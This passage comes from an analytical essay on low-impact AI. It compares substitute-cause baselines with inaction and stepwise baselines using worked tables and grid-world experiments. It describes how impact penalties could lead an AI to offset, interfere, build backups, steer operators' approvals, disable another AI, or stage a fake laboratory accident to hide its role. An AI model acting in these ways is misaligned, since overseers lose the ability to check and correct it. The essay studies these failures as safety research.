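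| Comparison world | Chance of a release there | R for the cleaner procedure | R for the usual procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same instructions, sent by noise | Same as with the AI | 0 | 0 |
| A typical successful shutdown | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 |
| The reactor is off, by stipulation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| A careful shutdown that the designers name | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

When the comparison is with a typical shutdown, the AI prefers the usual procedure at every positive μ. An AI that had only the cleaner procedure could reduce R to zero by deliberately causing leaks until the chance of a release reached 30%.

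Counting only increases in probability would not fix this, because a cleaner shutdown increases the probability of no release from 0.70 to 0.99. The formula treats "release" and "no release" as two values of one variable, so somebody has to specify which is worse. That is easy for radiation, but a list of millions or billions of variables would need a judgement for each one.

The last row of the table shows an easier remedy, in which the designers name a good way to shut down a reactor, even if few crews manage it. The AI's procedure is slightly better than the named one, but it is penalised only 0.01 for this. The fault therefore comes from using the typical case as the standard, and it shrinks as the named case gets closer to the best possible one. For a task that nobody has done well, the designers may have no good case to name.

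### What a good plan still adds to the penalty

The reactor is one example of a general problem. Any solution much better than the substitute's differs from the comparison world because it is better. If luck usually finds a cure that works for half of all patients, a cure that works for everyone counts as unusual, just as one that poisons half of them would.

Sometimes people would welcome this. Suppose a fortune must grow tenfold to earn a success announcement, and only one in a hundred of those that do so by luck grows a hundredfold. If the AI gives advice that is certain to multiply the money by a hundred, and the size of the fortune is on the list, R is 0.99, so the AI does better by aiming for a more ordinary success. This limits how much wealth and power its users can gain from one answer, which is a large part of what a low-impact AI is for. But the same mechanism also spoils a shutdown,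 because the formula does not distinguish the two cases.

Resources the AI uses also count, unless the named cause uses them too. Suppose the named cause is a lucky cure from a common mould, and the AI's cure needs most of the world's platinum. The penalty would include the whole rise in the price of platinum, so the AI would look for a cure that needs less. This is reasonable if another cure exists. If the platinum cure is the only one, the penalty doesn't distinguish this necessary use from waste, and the AI might give up the cure to save the metal. The designers can allow for resource use that they foresee by including it in the named cause.

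Recognition of the AI's role is harder to deal with. News that an AI did something counts as impact unless people in the comparison world also credit the AI. They credit it if the designers hold the message or the announcement fixed, but not if the designers stipulate that the goal was achieved or attribute the achievement to a hospital laboratory.

The AI then gains by hiding its part. Suppose that delivering a cure openly has a 0.97 chance of producing reports that an AI cured cancer, and that in the comparison world the cure came from a laboratory accident. Delivering the cure openly has an R of 0.97. If the AI instead had the right culture placed in a laboratory dish, and a technician found it and took it for an accident, R would be close to zero. The AI would score best by staging the accident its designers imagined. Yudkowsky remarks that even people who want an AI to conceal its existence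 have little reason to want the events to go unnoticed. People also can't check or correct an AI that hides its work, which makes this incentive worse than the publicity it avoids.

The designers can remove this incentive by specifying a comparison world in which the laboratory finds the cure but people falsely believe that the AI supplied it. The sealed room removes the incentive physically. Both methods require the designers to notice that the actual and comparison worlds differ in who gets the credit. If they overlook this, they may not find out, because a successful deception looks like an ordinary lucky discovery.

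### Trying to match a world that is out of reach

Paint, platinum and credit all leave some difference between a useful AI's world and the comparison world, and an AI with a high μ will try to reduce that difference. Armstrong (2017) explains in *Low impact versus low side effects* why this can be dangerous. He observes that his approach and that of Victoria Krakovna, who works on preventing AI systems from causing side effects, both define an ideal baseline and penalise distance from it. With low impact, designers can be confident that the AI is able to stay close to the baseline, but they cannot be confident of this if the baseline is a world in which the task got done without side effects.

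Once the AI is some distance from the ideal, it chooses between different ways of deviating from it, and people may dislike its choice. *Low impact versus low side effects* gives the example of an AI that takes control of all human brains. The AI is penalised for changing a few variables, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, but it can then direct all human behaviour to bring everything else close to the baseline.

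The bare goal state gives an AI the strongest incentive to offset. Doing nothing still gives an R of zero if the designers stipulate the goal on both sides, but no useful plan comes near that. Ordinary painting is already penalised for billions of litres of paint that the comparison lacks. If the penalty adds up separate gaps, an AI that could not avoid buying the paint might still reduce its total by suppressing the newspaper stories, propping up the paint manufacturers' competitors and keeping the paint workers' wages at their old level. Each of these reverses a harmless consequence of the work, so the AI is offsetting again, but now it undoes the consequences of its method instead of those of the goal.

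Naming a realistic cause reduces the problem, because ordinary work in the comparison world also sells paint and raises wages. This is a reason to choose a substitute cause with some side effects of its own, since any real success will look disruptive compared with an imagined one that has too few.

### Whether the line needs human values

In a May 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said it is probably impossible to build an impact measure that both ignores human values and is useful in the way people want. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher.

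Krakovna retells an example of Armstrong's that shows the difficulty. A robot crossing the side of a swimming pool might knock a bucket of water into it. People may not care if the water in the bucket is ordinary, but they will if it is some special kind. The robot's motion and the splash are much the same in both cases, so a measure that includes no information about what people value must give them about the same penalty. A heavy penalty stops the robot from doing something harmless, and a light one lets it destroy something precious. Krakovna isn't sure how much she likes this example, but she accepts the general conclusion.

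Comparing with a world in which the robot reached the other side by another route does not avoid the problem. If the designers stipulate that the robot is simply there, the bucket still stands in the comparison world, so spilling ordinary water is penalised as much as spilling special water. If they compare with most ways of crossing, the penalty depends on how many of those ways knock over the bucket, whatever is in it.

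The outcome changes if the substitute is a person who knows what is in the bucket. Someone in a hurry might kick over ordinary water but would step around special water, so the comparison world has a spill only when the water is ordinary. This is what people want, and it requires no explicit rule about buckets. The measure still relies on human values, because it reproduces those shown in the person's behaviour. It also reproduces the person's faults, as when the usual crew releases radiation in 30% of shutdowns.

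This approach is close to Krakovna's own reply. She doesn't think it very important that a measure be free of values. Designers can build preferences into it by how they describe the world or by weighting some variables more than others. The obvious objection is that an AI that has to learn people's preferences for this purpose might as well learn their values in general and drop the impact measure. Krakovna says she is not certain about this, but she suggests that a separate measure might make the AI's goals easier to interpret, because one identifiable part of them would stand for low impact.

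### A short list of permitted effects

Arbital suggests that a given task may have only a limited number of good consequences, even if no general formula can separate them from the bad ones. Once the designers have specified that a cancer cure is allowed to make people feel healthier, keep more people alive and so increase resource use, the AI can minimise all its other effects.

The simplest way to write such an exception is to delete the affected variable from the list. If the designers delete the size of the population, a cure that raises it no longer adds to R, but a plague that lowers it doesn't add to R through that variable either. Comparing with a world where the cure arrived by luck keeps population on the list and changes its expected value, so the plague still adds to R.

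A substitute-cause baseline therefore exempts the side effects of success without anyone having to list them. If cured patients retire later, pension funds run short or hospitals close their cancer wards, the same things happen in the comparison world, so they are exempt even if the designers never thought of them. A written list exempts only what its authors foresaw, but people can read it and strike out items they dislike. The comparison world exempts the unwelcome consequences of the imagined success along with the welcome ones. If the lucky cure would also cause a ruinous pension crisis, R would not penalise the crisis.

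Krakovna also suggested that designers put the wanted results in the AI's reward and use the impact measure only for what the AI should avoid. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that anyone could specify all the benefits of a task in advance. His examples were a cure for cancer and the internet, which is valuable because of the many things people go on to do with it. Krakovna agreed that listing all the good consequences would be hard, and that it can be hard to tell them apart from side effects. Pollution from a new nuclear power plant and longer lives after a cure both follow from a finished task, but people want the AI to clean up the pollution and not undo the longer lives.

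She mentioned that resetting the baseline when the AI completes its task might get around this. The AI would then compare the world with what would follow from the finished work, so it would have no reason to undo the cure. She called the idea "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer yet. One weakness is that the reset would stop counting the further spread of replicating paint. When the last car turns pink, the machines are already on it, so their further spread becomes part of the new baseline, and stopping them would count as a change from it. A comparison with ordinary painters still counts the spread, whenever the comparison starts, because their paint doesn't replicate.

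### Asking the operators

Yudkowsky's other fallback is for the AI to list all the large effects of its plan in order of size, and for the operators to decide at the time which ones to allow. The measure would then no longer have to distinguish good effects from bad ones. It would only have to be reliable enough that the list includes every effect people would call large.

A substitute-cause baseline could help operators a great deal when they review a plan's effects, though none of its proposers describes using it this way. Suppose a plan to cure cancer has 1,000 noticeable effects, 980 of which would follow from any cure. If the baseline is a world with the AI off, the operators must review all 1,000, and the largest are probably benefits, such as fewer deaths. They might approve hundreds of welcome effects before reaching a harmful one, and by then they may be reading carelessly. If the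 baseline is instead a world where cancer was cured by luck, they review only the 20 effects specific to the AI's method, which is few enough to examine properly.

The shorter list depends on a well-chosen comparison world. If the imagined cure has harmful effects of its own, the list omits them, so the operators would benefit from also reviewing the comparison world once, before the AI starts planning.

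The AI may also try to influence the answers. Arbital notes that an AI with such a procedure may prefer that its programmers approve more effects, and may look for harmful effects that they would approve by mistake. The designers would have to build the AI without this preference. An AI that plans over several rounds could have a similar incentive to steer its programmers towards requests with less impact. The effects that a clever AI could most easily get past the operators are those that look like ordinary consequences of success, and a substitute-cause baseline does not expose an effect that really is an ordinary consequence.

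## When another agent supplies the result

In the examples so far, designers chose the substitute cause, such as noise on a wire, a chatbot in the box or a lucky researcher. But sometimes another agent really would do the job if the AI didn't, so the result appears in the comparison world even if the designers don't want it there. Arbital describes a simple case, the backup problem, and credits Armstrong with noticing it. Two AIs have the same task and normally divide the work, but if one does nothing, the other does all of it, taking nearly the same steps. Each AI's absence would therefore change almost nothing, so each calculates a tiny impact for itself, even if their combined impact is enormous.

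Suppose the task is to paint all cars pink. Both AIs would use the same method, and each has a 0.001 chance of being off. The variables are whether the cars turn pink and whether self-copying machines are spreading.

| Comparison world | R for ordinary paint | R for self-copying paint |
|---|---|---|
| This AI off, the other free to take over | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| This AI off, the other kept idle | 1 | 1 |
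| The same, with the cars stipulated pink on both sides | 0 | 1 |

If the other AI is free to take over, the penalty ignores the machines as well as the pink cars, because that AI's own method would produce both. Designers who only suppose another cause can choose one that produces the pink cars without the machines, so that the penalty exempts the result people want but still counts the unwanted machines.

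How much of the AI's impact a real backup hides depends on how the backup would do the job. If the backup were a crew of human painters with spray guns, self-copying paint would have an R of 1, because the crew would never use it. The chatbot that stood in for the AI in the standard example was also a real agent, but designers chose it because it was too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### Keeping the other agent idle

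Philosophers defining harm have met the same difficulty. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone near two camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone can't tell the camps apart and bombs the refugees by mistake. They would all have died anyway, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

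Their definition of causation solves this by allowing the comparison to keep some other facts as they actually were. The rebels killed nobody, because the drone struck first. If that fact stays fixed and the bombing is taken away, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) similarly treats a case in which someone steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before another thief would have. The calculation blocks the effect of the actual theft on the other thief's behaviour, so the whole loss counts against the person who took the clubs.

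For the two AIs, this means keeping the other AI idle in the comparison world. The self-copying machines then count in full as impact, but so do the pink cars, as the middle row of the table shows. So designers need to keep the other AI idle and also stipulate that the wanted result occurs.

Beckers and colleagues instead separate harm from benefit by giving each outcome a utility and choosing a default. An event does harm only if it causes an outcome worse than the default. Beckers and colleagues regard possible disagreement about the right default as a feature of the definition. An impact penalty that used this method would also need a judgement of value.

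Keeping other agents idle is also hard when many of them respond to the AI. If designers fixed everyone's behaviour at its actual value, car owners in the comparison world would complain about pink paint on cars that were still blue. Designers therefore have to decide which agents count as backups, and a backup they don't know about would still hide the damage.

### A backup built during an earlier task

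An AI might create its own backup. In Arbital's example, an AI builds a second agent during one task, and the two then take the same steps the AI would have taken alone, so the second agent adds no impact to that task. When the next task begins, the backup already exists, and each agent can regard its own contribution as negligible.

Naiff and Goel argue that a measure based on the state of the world, such as the long list of variables in Armstrong and Levinstein, counts an AI's effects the same way whether it acts directly or through a subagent (another agent it creates). That is true as long as the comparison world has no subagent in it. Once designers take a fresh baseline for the next task, the subagent is in both the actual and comparison worlds, and the measure no longer counts what the subagent would do in the AI's place.

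The obvious fix is to keep the old baseline, so that the AI has to consider during its first task how a backup would affect its impact in later ones. But Arbital points out that an AI that minimises its impact across tasks has a new reason to interfere. It might use the first task to install something that makes the weather more regular, so that its later actions disturb the weather less.

### Two AIs with half an answer each

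Armstrong also found a use for a related setup, *high impact from low impact*, in which neither AI can produce the result alone, unlike in the backup problem, where either can. One AI supplies the x-coordinate for a laser that could destroy an asteroid heading for Earth, and another supplies the y-coordinate. Armstrong and Levinstein call them Alice and Bob.

X is the event that Alice starts, and Y the event that Bob does. Alice's goal is to output the correct x-coordinate and have a low impact, but only worlds where Bob is off count toward that goal. In those worlds, nobody has the correct y-coordinate, so the laser misses regardless of what Alice does, and outputting the correct x-coordinate has a low impact. Bob reasons the same way about worlds where Alice is off. In reality, both are almost certainly on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

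If each AI has a 0.001 chance of being off, both are on with probability 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. The designers can reduce the remaining risk further, because Alice's calculation is conditional on Bob's absence, however unlikely that is. The table shows Alice's penalty for each combination of whether the asteroid strikes and whether she has taken over the world.

| Alice's plan | R, expecting Bob to be on as usual | R, supposing Bob is off |
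|---|---|---|
| Output nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Output the correct x-coordinate | 0.999 | About 0 |
| Output it and take over the world | 1 | 1 |

Alice still incurs the full penalty for escaping, since an escape changes the world whether or not Bob is running. The penalty also covers dangerous content in the coordinate. The comet design exempted everything in the AI's message, but here people receive Alice's number even in the worlds where Bob is off. If the digits hid instructions that led somebody to build a dangerous machine, that would happen in those worlds too and count as impact.

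A reader of the post objected that people might obtain the y-coordinate in some other way. How much this matters depends on how they might get it. If Bob's absence leaves 20 random bits in place of the coordinate, the chance that those bits are correct is about one in a million, and Alice's R is the same. But if astronomers have a 0.3 chance of working out the coordinate themselves, R is 0.3, and Alice stays silent for any μ above about 3.3. The method therefore suits tasks in which half an answer is nearly useless.

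Few tasks split as neatly as a pair of coordinates, but another reader showed how to split a yes-or-no question. The method uses an unrelated puzzle that the AIs can solve and people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. One AI reports the answer to the puzzle, and the other reports whether the puzzle and the real question have different answers. Either report alone gives people no information about the real answer. Together they reveal it, because anyone who knows the puzzle's answer and whether the two answers differ can work out the real one.

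### What Alice believes about Bob

Another reader remarked sarcastically that Armstrong had outsmarted an AI, and added that a real one would notice the trick. But the design doesn't require Alice to hold a false belief. *Utility vs Probability* shows how designers can get the same behaviour by changing what an AI values. Alice's expected gain from choosing action α over action ω is

P(Y) × (gain if Bob is on) + P(¬Y) × (gain if Bob is off)

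Doubling the gain in one kind of world affects Alice's choices the same way as doubling the odds of that kind of world. If the designers multiply the gain by zero wherever Bob is on, Alice chooses as if Bob were certainly off, even though Alice correctly believes that Bob is almost certainly on. Knowing the whole plan would give Alice no reason to act differently.

This works only if Alice can't affect whether Bob starts. If Alice scores 1 for a correct coordinate when Bob is off and always scores 0 when Bob is on, its expected score is 0.001, but it could raise this almost to 1 by disabling Bob. The penalty would not prevent that, because a device that disables a running Bob does nothing in worlds where Bob is already off.

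The designers can remove the incentive by adding a constant to Alice's score in the worlds with Bob, so that worlds with and without him are worth the same on average. But this balance may not last. *Utility vs Probability* gives the example of an AI that is indifferent to a coin toss until someone it dislikes bets on the outcome. The correction has to hold after every event that could happen before Bob starts.

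A reader asked Armstrong why the design splits the coordinates between two AIs. If designers can make an AI act as if something were false, they could ask one AI for both coordinates and have it assume that nobody will receive the answer. Armstrong replied that "deflect the meteor without undue impact" is hard to define, while reduced impact is easier and false belief much easier, so he wanted to combine the two easier concepts. The split also keeps part of the answer under the penalty. If a single AI assumes that its answer never arrives, the penalty covers none of the answer's effects. Alice assumes only that Bob's half is missing, so the penalty still covers the effects of its own half.

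A more serious objection is that Alice judges its actions by their effects on a world that the asteroid is about to ruin. One reader imagined Alice running a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware. If Alice sells only to people who won't want their money back before the impact, the fraud does little additional damage in a world where the asteroid hits. But in the actual world, the laser works and the investors ask for their money. Alice incurs almost no penalty for harming anything the asteroid would have destroyed, so the method is weakest in emergencies like the one Armstrong used to illustrate it.

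### When the AIs can see each other

Alice and Bob only send numbers. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the design fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around and meet. Each robot must then act as though the other were off, even while watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to invent complicated explanations for this, making their behaviour undefined.

Armstrong had explored such failures in *The president didn't die*, which considers AIs designed to act as if a particular event had occurred. In one version, the AI disbelieves any evidence to the contrary. If the event would have led to a nuclear war that destroyed Paris, an AI walking through an intact Paris has to conclude that someone has hidden the crater behind fake buildings. The more contrary evidence it finds, the larger the conspiracy it must believe in, and it acts on that belief.

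Daniel Dewey suggested another version, in which the AI learns normally but flips the one fact just before each prediction. When that AI sees an intact barracks in Paris, it doesn't suspect a hoax and starts digging under the "rubble" to find out what remains.

Changing Alice's values instead of its beliefs avoids the delusion but not the odd behaviour. Suppose a faulty camera or a hoax has a one-in-a-million chance of making Alice see Bob when Bob is off. When Alice sees Bob, the probability that Bob is off drops to about one in a billion. Alice knows this, but its score depends only on worlds where Bob is off, so it does whatever would be best if the camera were faulty or the sighting were a hoax.

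### Extending "low impact" to the other case

The designers could instead try to teach Alice what low impact means in worlds where Bob is off, then have Alice apply that idea in worlds where Bob is on. Alice would write code for a robot whose goals use general concepts such as "don't take over the world". The robot would then meet Bob's robot and aim the laser.

The robot might also learn "don't help to hit the asteroid", since that too would be a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein think the designers can handle this by exempting a successful deflection, as in the same-goal-state form of the substitute-cause baseline. The harder problem is that a concept can describe low impact correctly in every world where Bob is off and still be disastrous where Bob is on. Their example is a concept under which nothing happens if Bob is off and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on.

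A concept doesn't have to be so contrived, either. In *The president didn't die*, an AI behaves safely in worlds where the US president dies on 1 April and a warmongering vice president would start a nuclear war on taking office. One safe rule is "launch a coup if the vice president ever becomes president". In those worlds, "launch a coup on 2 April" has the same effect. But if the president lives, an AI following the first rule does nothing, while one following the second overthrows a harmless government.

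A robot that Alice builds can contain the same kind of split. *High impact from low impact continued* identifies this as a critical flaw in the two-AI design, because Alice can meet its goal by building a robot that outputs the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The post proposes adding a condition to Alice's utility. A hypothetical superintelligence would examine Alice's output, knowing that Alice had assumed some event didn't happen but not which one. Alice would fail the test if the superintelligence could work out that the event was Bob being turned on. The hope is that a robot built to behave well in many unpredictable situations without Bob, and designed with no reference to Bob, would behave just as well with Bob present.

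The philosopher Nelson Goodman had shown why rules like these are hard to exclude. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before a given future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the rest. Goodman (1984) argued that reasoning from past cases to new ones is valid only if it uses the right categories, whether or not its conclusion turns out to be true.

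The date in grue's definition is not a good reason to reject it, because green can also be defined with a date. As the course notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explain, if "bleen" means blue before the date and green after it, then green means grue before the date and bleen after it. Someone who started with grue and bleen would find green the artificial concept.

In *Green emeralds, grue diamonds*, Armstrong suggests that the difference between green and grue lies in how people learn things. On Earth, they can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and they can learn the time from a clock. But they can hardly ever learn that something is grue without knowing both. This is a fact about our world. On an imaginary planet with several green suns that never set and one blue sun that does, diamonds look green at some hours and blue at others. People there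 would recognise this as a property of the object, and we would call it white.

*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* turns this idea into a formula. Let Z be a candidate concept, Y the event that Bob is on, and E the evidence that the AI expects to find. The designers prefer a Z with a low variance, across possible evidence, of

log [ P(Y and Z|E) × P(¬Y and ¬Z|E) / ( P(Y and ¬Z|E) × P(¬Y and Z|E) ) ]

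This measures how strongly Y and Z are associated. Take Z to be "a nuclear war starts", and suppose that learning of a war gives no information about Bob. The expression is then always log 1 = 0, so its variance is zero. Next, take Z to be the concept from Armstrong and Levinstein, which is true if there is peace and Bob is off, or war and Bob is on. If the probability of war is n, the expression equals 2 log(n/(1 − n)). With natural logarithms, that is about −9.2 when war has a 1% chance and +9.2 when it has a 99% chance. The variance is large, so the formula rules out the concept.

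A powerful AI could defeat such a test by smashing clocks, hiding objects in boxes and putting up detectors for bleen until bleen was easier to learn about than blue. The formula therefore uses an imagined sampling of the world at the moment the AIs start, which the AI can't tamper with.

Armstrong added a rule that a concept's probability may change by a factor of no more than 100 depending on whether the other AI is on. In his version, the laser reduces the odds of an impact about tenfold, so the fate of the Earth is within the limit. Seeing another robot exceeds the limit, because that would be almost impossible if the other AI were off. The robot's goals therefore can't refer to the other robot, and the robot should keep aiming.

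But the limit permits too much. A reply under the post concedes that a hundredfold increase in the chance of something like nuclear war is not safe, since it could raise a one-in-a-thousand chance to one in ten. The reply proposes a limit of 2, with an exemption for an announcement that the asteroid missed. This brings back the success announcement and the kind of exemption that Armstrong had split the coordinates to avoid. The discussion ends with the remark that there might be a fatal flaw. Armstrong wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound, and his paper with Levinstein describes the research as ongoing.

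### Many AIs with a small impact each

People want the combined effect of Alice and Bob, but the same arithmetic applies to unwanted combinations, such as the series of low-impact AIs that Armstrong and Levinstein worry about. Suppose each of 200 AIs adds an independent 0.005 chance of a financial crash. With μ at 10, the penalty takes only 0.05 from a task worth 1, so all of them go ahead, and the chance of a crash is about 0.63.

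Their patch, making the AIs indifferent to one another, doesn't reduce the risk of a crash in this example, because none of the 200 AIs relied on the others. Whether it helps in other cases depends on how the AIs' effects combine. Suppose again that each of two AIs has a 0.001 chance of being off.

| Harm | R if each AI expects the other to be on as usual | R if each AI supposes the other is off |
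|---|---|---|
| Either AI would cause it alone | 0.001 | 1 |
| It happens only if both AIs act | 0.999 | 0 |

Indifference solves the backup problem, because each AI now compares its actions with a world in which nobody takes over. But it also makes the AIs miss harms that take two contributors to cause. If two AIs make different cleaning fluids that give off a poisonous gas when mixed, each AI will find its own product harmless. Alice and Bob can deflect the asteroid together for the same reason.

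The designers could calculate both values of R and use the larger, but that would penalise the asteroid rescue again. Even that isn't enough with three AIs. Suppose three robots each carry a large shelf through a warehouse corridor, and any two shelves are enough to block it. Each robot's R is zero whether the other two are both present or both absent, because two shelves already block the corridor and one shelf alone doesn't. The harm appears only when a robot considers the case in which exactly one of the others is present, and the number of combinations of present and absent robots to consider doubles with every robot added.

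Another approach measures the combined damage and then divides it. The warehouse comes from Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, who study robots that are harmless alone but cause side effects together. A central monitor calculates the penalty R_N for what all the robots do jointly. It then asks how far each robot could have lowered that penalty by changing something under its own control, such as the size of its box. Robot i's share is

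B_i = R_N × b_i / (sum of all the b's), where b_i = ½ (R* + ε + R_N − lowest penalty robot i could have achieved)

Here R* is the largest possible joint penalty and ε is a small constant. The shares always add up to R_N, so the whole penalty is assigned. If the blocked corridor carries a penalty of 12, each of the three robots receives 4, although none of them could have cleared it alone. Each robot then plans again with its own share, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian report that this reduces side effects in simulation and with real robots.

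The division can be unfair when no single robot could have helped. A fourth robot with a small box couldn't have cleared the corridor either, so the formula gives all four robots a penalty of 3. The method also needs a monitor that observes every robot and already has a model of which joint effects are bad. A warehouse owner can provide one. But Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a method that doesn't need a list of harms, and no one has the owner's role when the AIs belong to different companies.

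## What experiments with other baselines show

No published experiment seems to have trained or tested an agent with a substitute-cause baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein worked with formulas and thought experiments, and Krakovna told AXRP that she sees their paper as exploring impact "in a more philosophical way". The closest evidence comes from tests of simpler baselines in toy environments. These tests show which mistakes each baseline leads to, and their cases are small enough to rework by hand with a substitute cause.

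### Sushi and a vase on conveyor belts

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, placed a learning agent in small grid worlds and subtracted an impact penalty from its reward. At each step the agent earns r − β·d, where r is the task reward, d is the distance between the current state and a baseline state, and β has the same role as μ. A later revision of the paper compares three baselines: the starting state (the world as it was when the agent began), the inaction baseline and the stepwise inaction baseline.

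Their main measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can get to other states:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In a world without chance events, R(x; y) is γ raised to the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and 0 if y cannot be reached. With γ = 0.99, a state four steps away has a reachability of about 0.96.

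In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt, and the designers want it to leave the dish alone. In the vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

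A score hidden from the agent is 1 if the agent behaves as the designers want and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | High |
| Inaction | Near 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | High |

The penalty caused both zeros, since the agent did well without it. In the starting state nobody has eaten the sushi. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, so it is penalized for what the person did. To avoid this penalty, the agent takes the sushi away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. With the inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

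The vase failure is a case of offsetting, like the cancer example. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. States with a broken vase are a few steps further away than they would have been. This loss of reachability is small, but the agent is penalized for it on every remaining step and loses no reward by moving. After collecting its reward, it therefore puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

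Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. A score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight values stopped the agent from putting the vase back. This procedure also makes the successful penalties look better than they would in practice, because a real designer has no hidden score to use when choosing β. The experiments also relied on a perfect simulator of what happens when the agent does nothing, and on computing reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical outside tiny worlds.

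Offsetting also depends on how the designers measure distance. With γ = 1, the measure counts only whether a state can be reached, not how long it takes to reach. After rescuing a vase, the agent can still put it back and break it, so if the measure ignores gains in reachability, the rescue adds no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset. But such a measure also ignores every other reversible change.

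### Letting a person lift the vase

A hand calculation shows what a substitute cause would change. It replaces reachability with a simpler measure, the number of steps on which the vase's condition (whole or broken) differs between the two worlds. In a 20-step episode, the vase would break at step 5 if left alone, but the agent can take it off the belt at step 2. If the agent puts the vase back at step 5, the vase breaks at step 8.

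For the substitute-cause baseline, the designers suppose that a person by the belt lifts the vase off at step 2 while the agent is idle. They suppose this lift in both worlds, as in the two-sided do(G) comparison.

| Plan | Inaction | Stepwise inaction, counting delayed effects | A person lifts the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift the vase and leave it | 50 − 16β | 50 − 16β | 50 |
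| Lift it, then put it back | 50 − 3β | 50 − 29β | 50 − 13β |

Under the inaction baseline, a rescued vase differs from the broken one on steps 5 to 20. Putting the vase back reduces the difference from 16 steps to three, so offsetting scores higher at every positive β. If a person lifts the vase in the comparison world instead, the vase stays whole there. Putting it back then creates 13 steps of difference, so the agent has a reason to leave it where it is.

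Stepwise inaction also removes the motive, but it does so by comparing each action with skipping that action. Lifting the vase incurs a penalty of 16β, because the vase would otherwise lie broken for 16 steps. After that, the vase would stay intact if the agent did nothing more, so putting it back adds a penalty of 13β.

But the stepwise baseline still penalizes the agent for the rescue itself. Once β exceeds 3.125, the agent does better to let the vase break. When the comparison includes the person's lift, no value of β discourages the rescue, so the designers can set a high β to guard against other damage.

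The result depends on what the designers suppose. If they suppose that the vase is whole at every step in both worlds, it counts as whole even if the agent breaks it, so the agent gets no penalty for putting it back. They have to suppose that the vase was lifted, which is one event at one time, and let everything afterwards follow from what the agent does.

A substitute-cause baseline would also pass the sushi test. If something else carried the agent to the goal square, the person at the end of the belt would still eat the dish, so taking it away would count as impact. A substitute cause changes only one thing about the inaction baseline, so the baseline still protects against interference as long as that change doesn't involve the dish.

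In a third environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a cruder measure, based only on how easily the agent could get to the baseline state. It failed here with all three baselines, since either push puts the starting state out of reach and incurs the maximum penalty. If the comparison world instead contains a careful person who pushed the box to the right and walked to the goal, an agent that does the same ends in exactly that state and incurs no penalty there. An agent that pushes the box into the corner can never reach that state and incurs the maximum penalty.

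Naming the cause thus allows a distinction that the crude measure cannot make. However, designers who already know which way to push the box could write that into the task reward. Naming the cause helps more when they can watch a competent person do the job but could not have written down the rules that person follows.

### What the stepwise baseline misses

The simplest form of the stepwise baseline ignores delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates the actual state and the baseline state forward with the agent idle and compares the results. The stepwise column in the table above assumes that these rollouts are used.

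Rollouts leave another gap. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, it stands idle in the rollout, the door stays open and the vase breaks, so the agent incurs a penalty. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to turn back and shut the door.

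Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want this kind, because the open door is only a means to the shopping. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. Its comparison world has a closed door and an unbroken vase, so closing the door brings the actual world closer to it. Krakovna had concluded from the earlier experiments that the stepwise baseline was better. In the AXRP interview she said that the door example had changed her mind, and that she would prefer something like the original inaction baseline, with some other way of preventing the bad kind of offsetting.

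Each of the three baselines therefore fails in a different one of these cases. In the first three rows of the table, the sushi and vase columns follow the experiments with relative reachability. The door column and the last row are worked out by hand.

| Comparison world | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase off the belt | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
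| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone else does the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the shopping trip, the last row supposes that a courier leaves the groceries on the doorstep, so the door stays shut and the vase stays whole. If the designers instead suppose that a flatmate goes out and forgets to close the door, the vase breaks in the comparison world, and an agent that closes the door increases its penalty.

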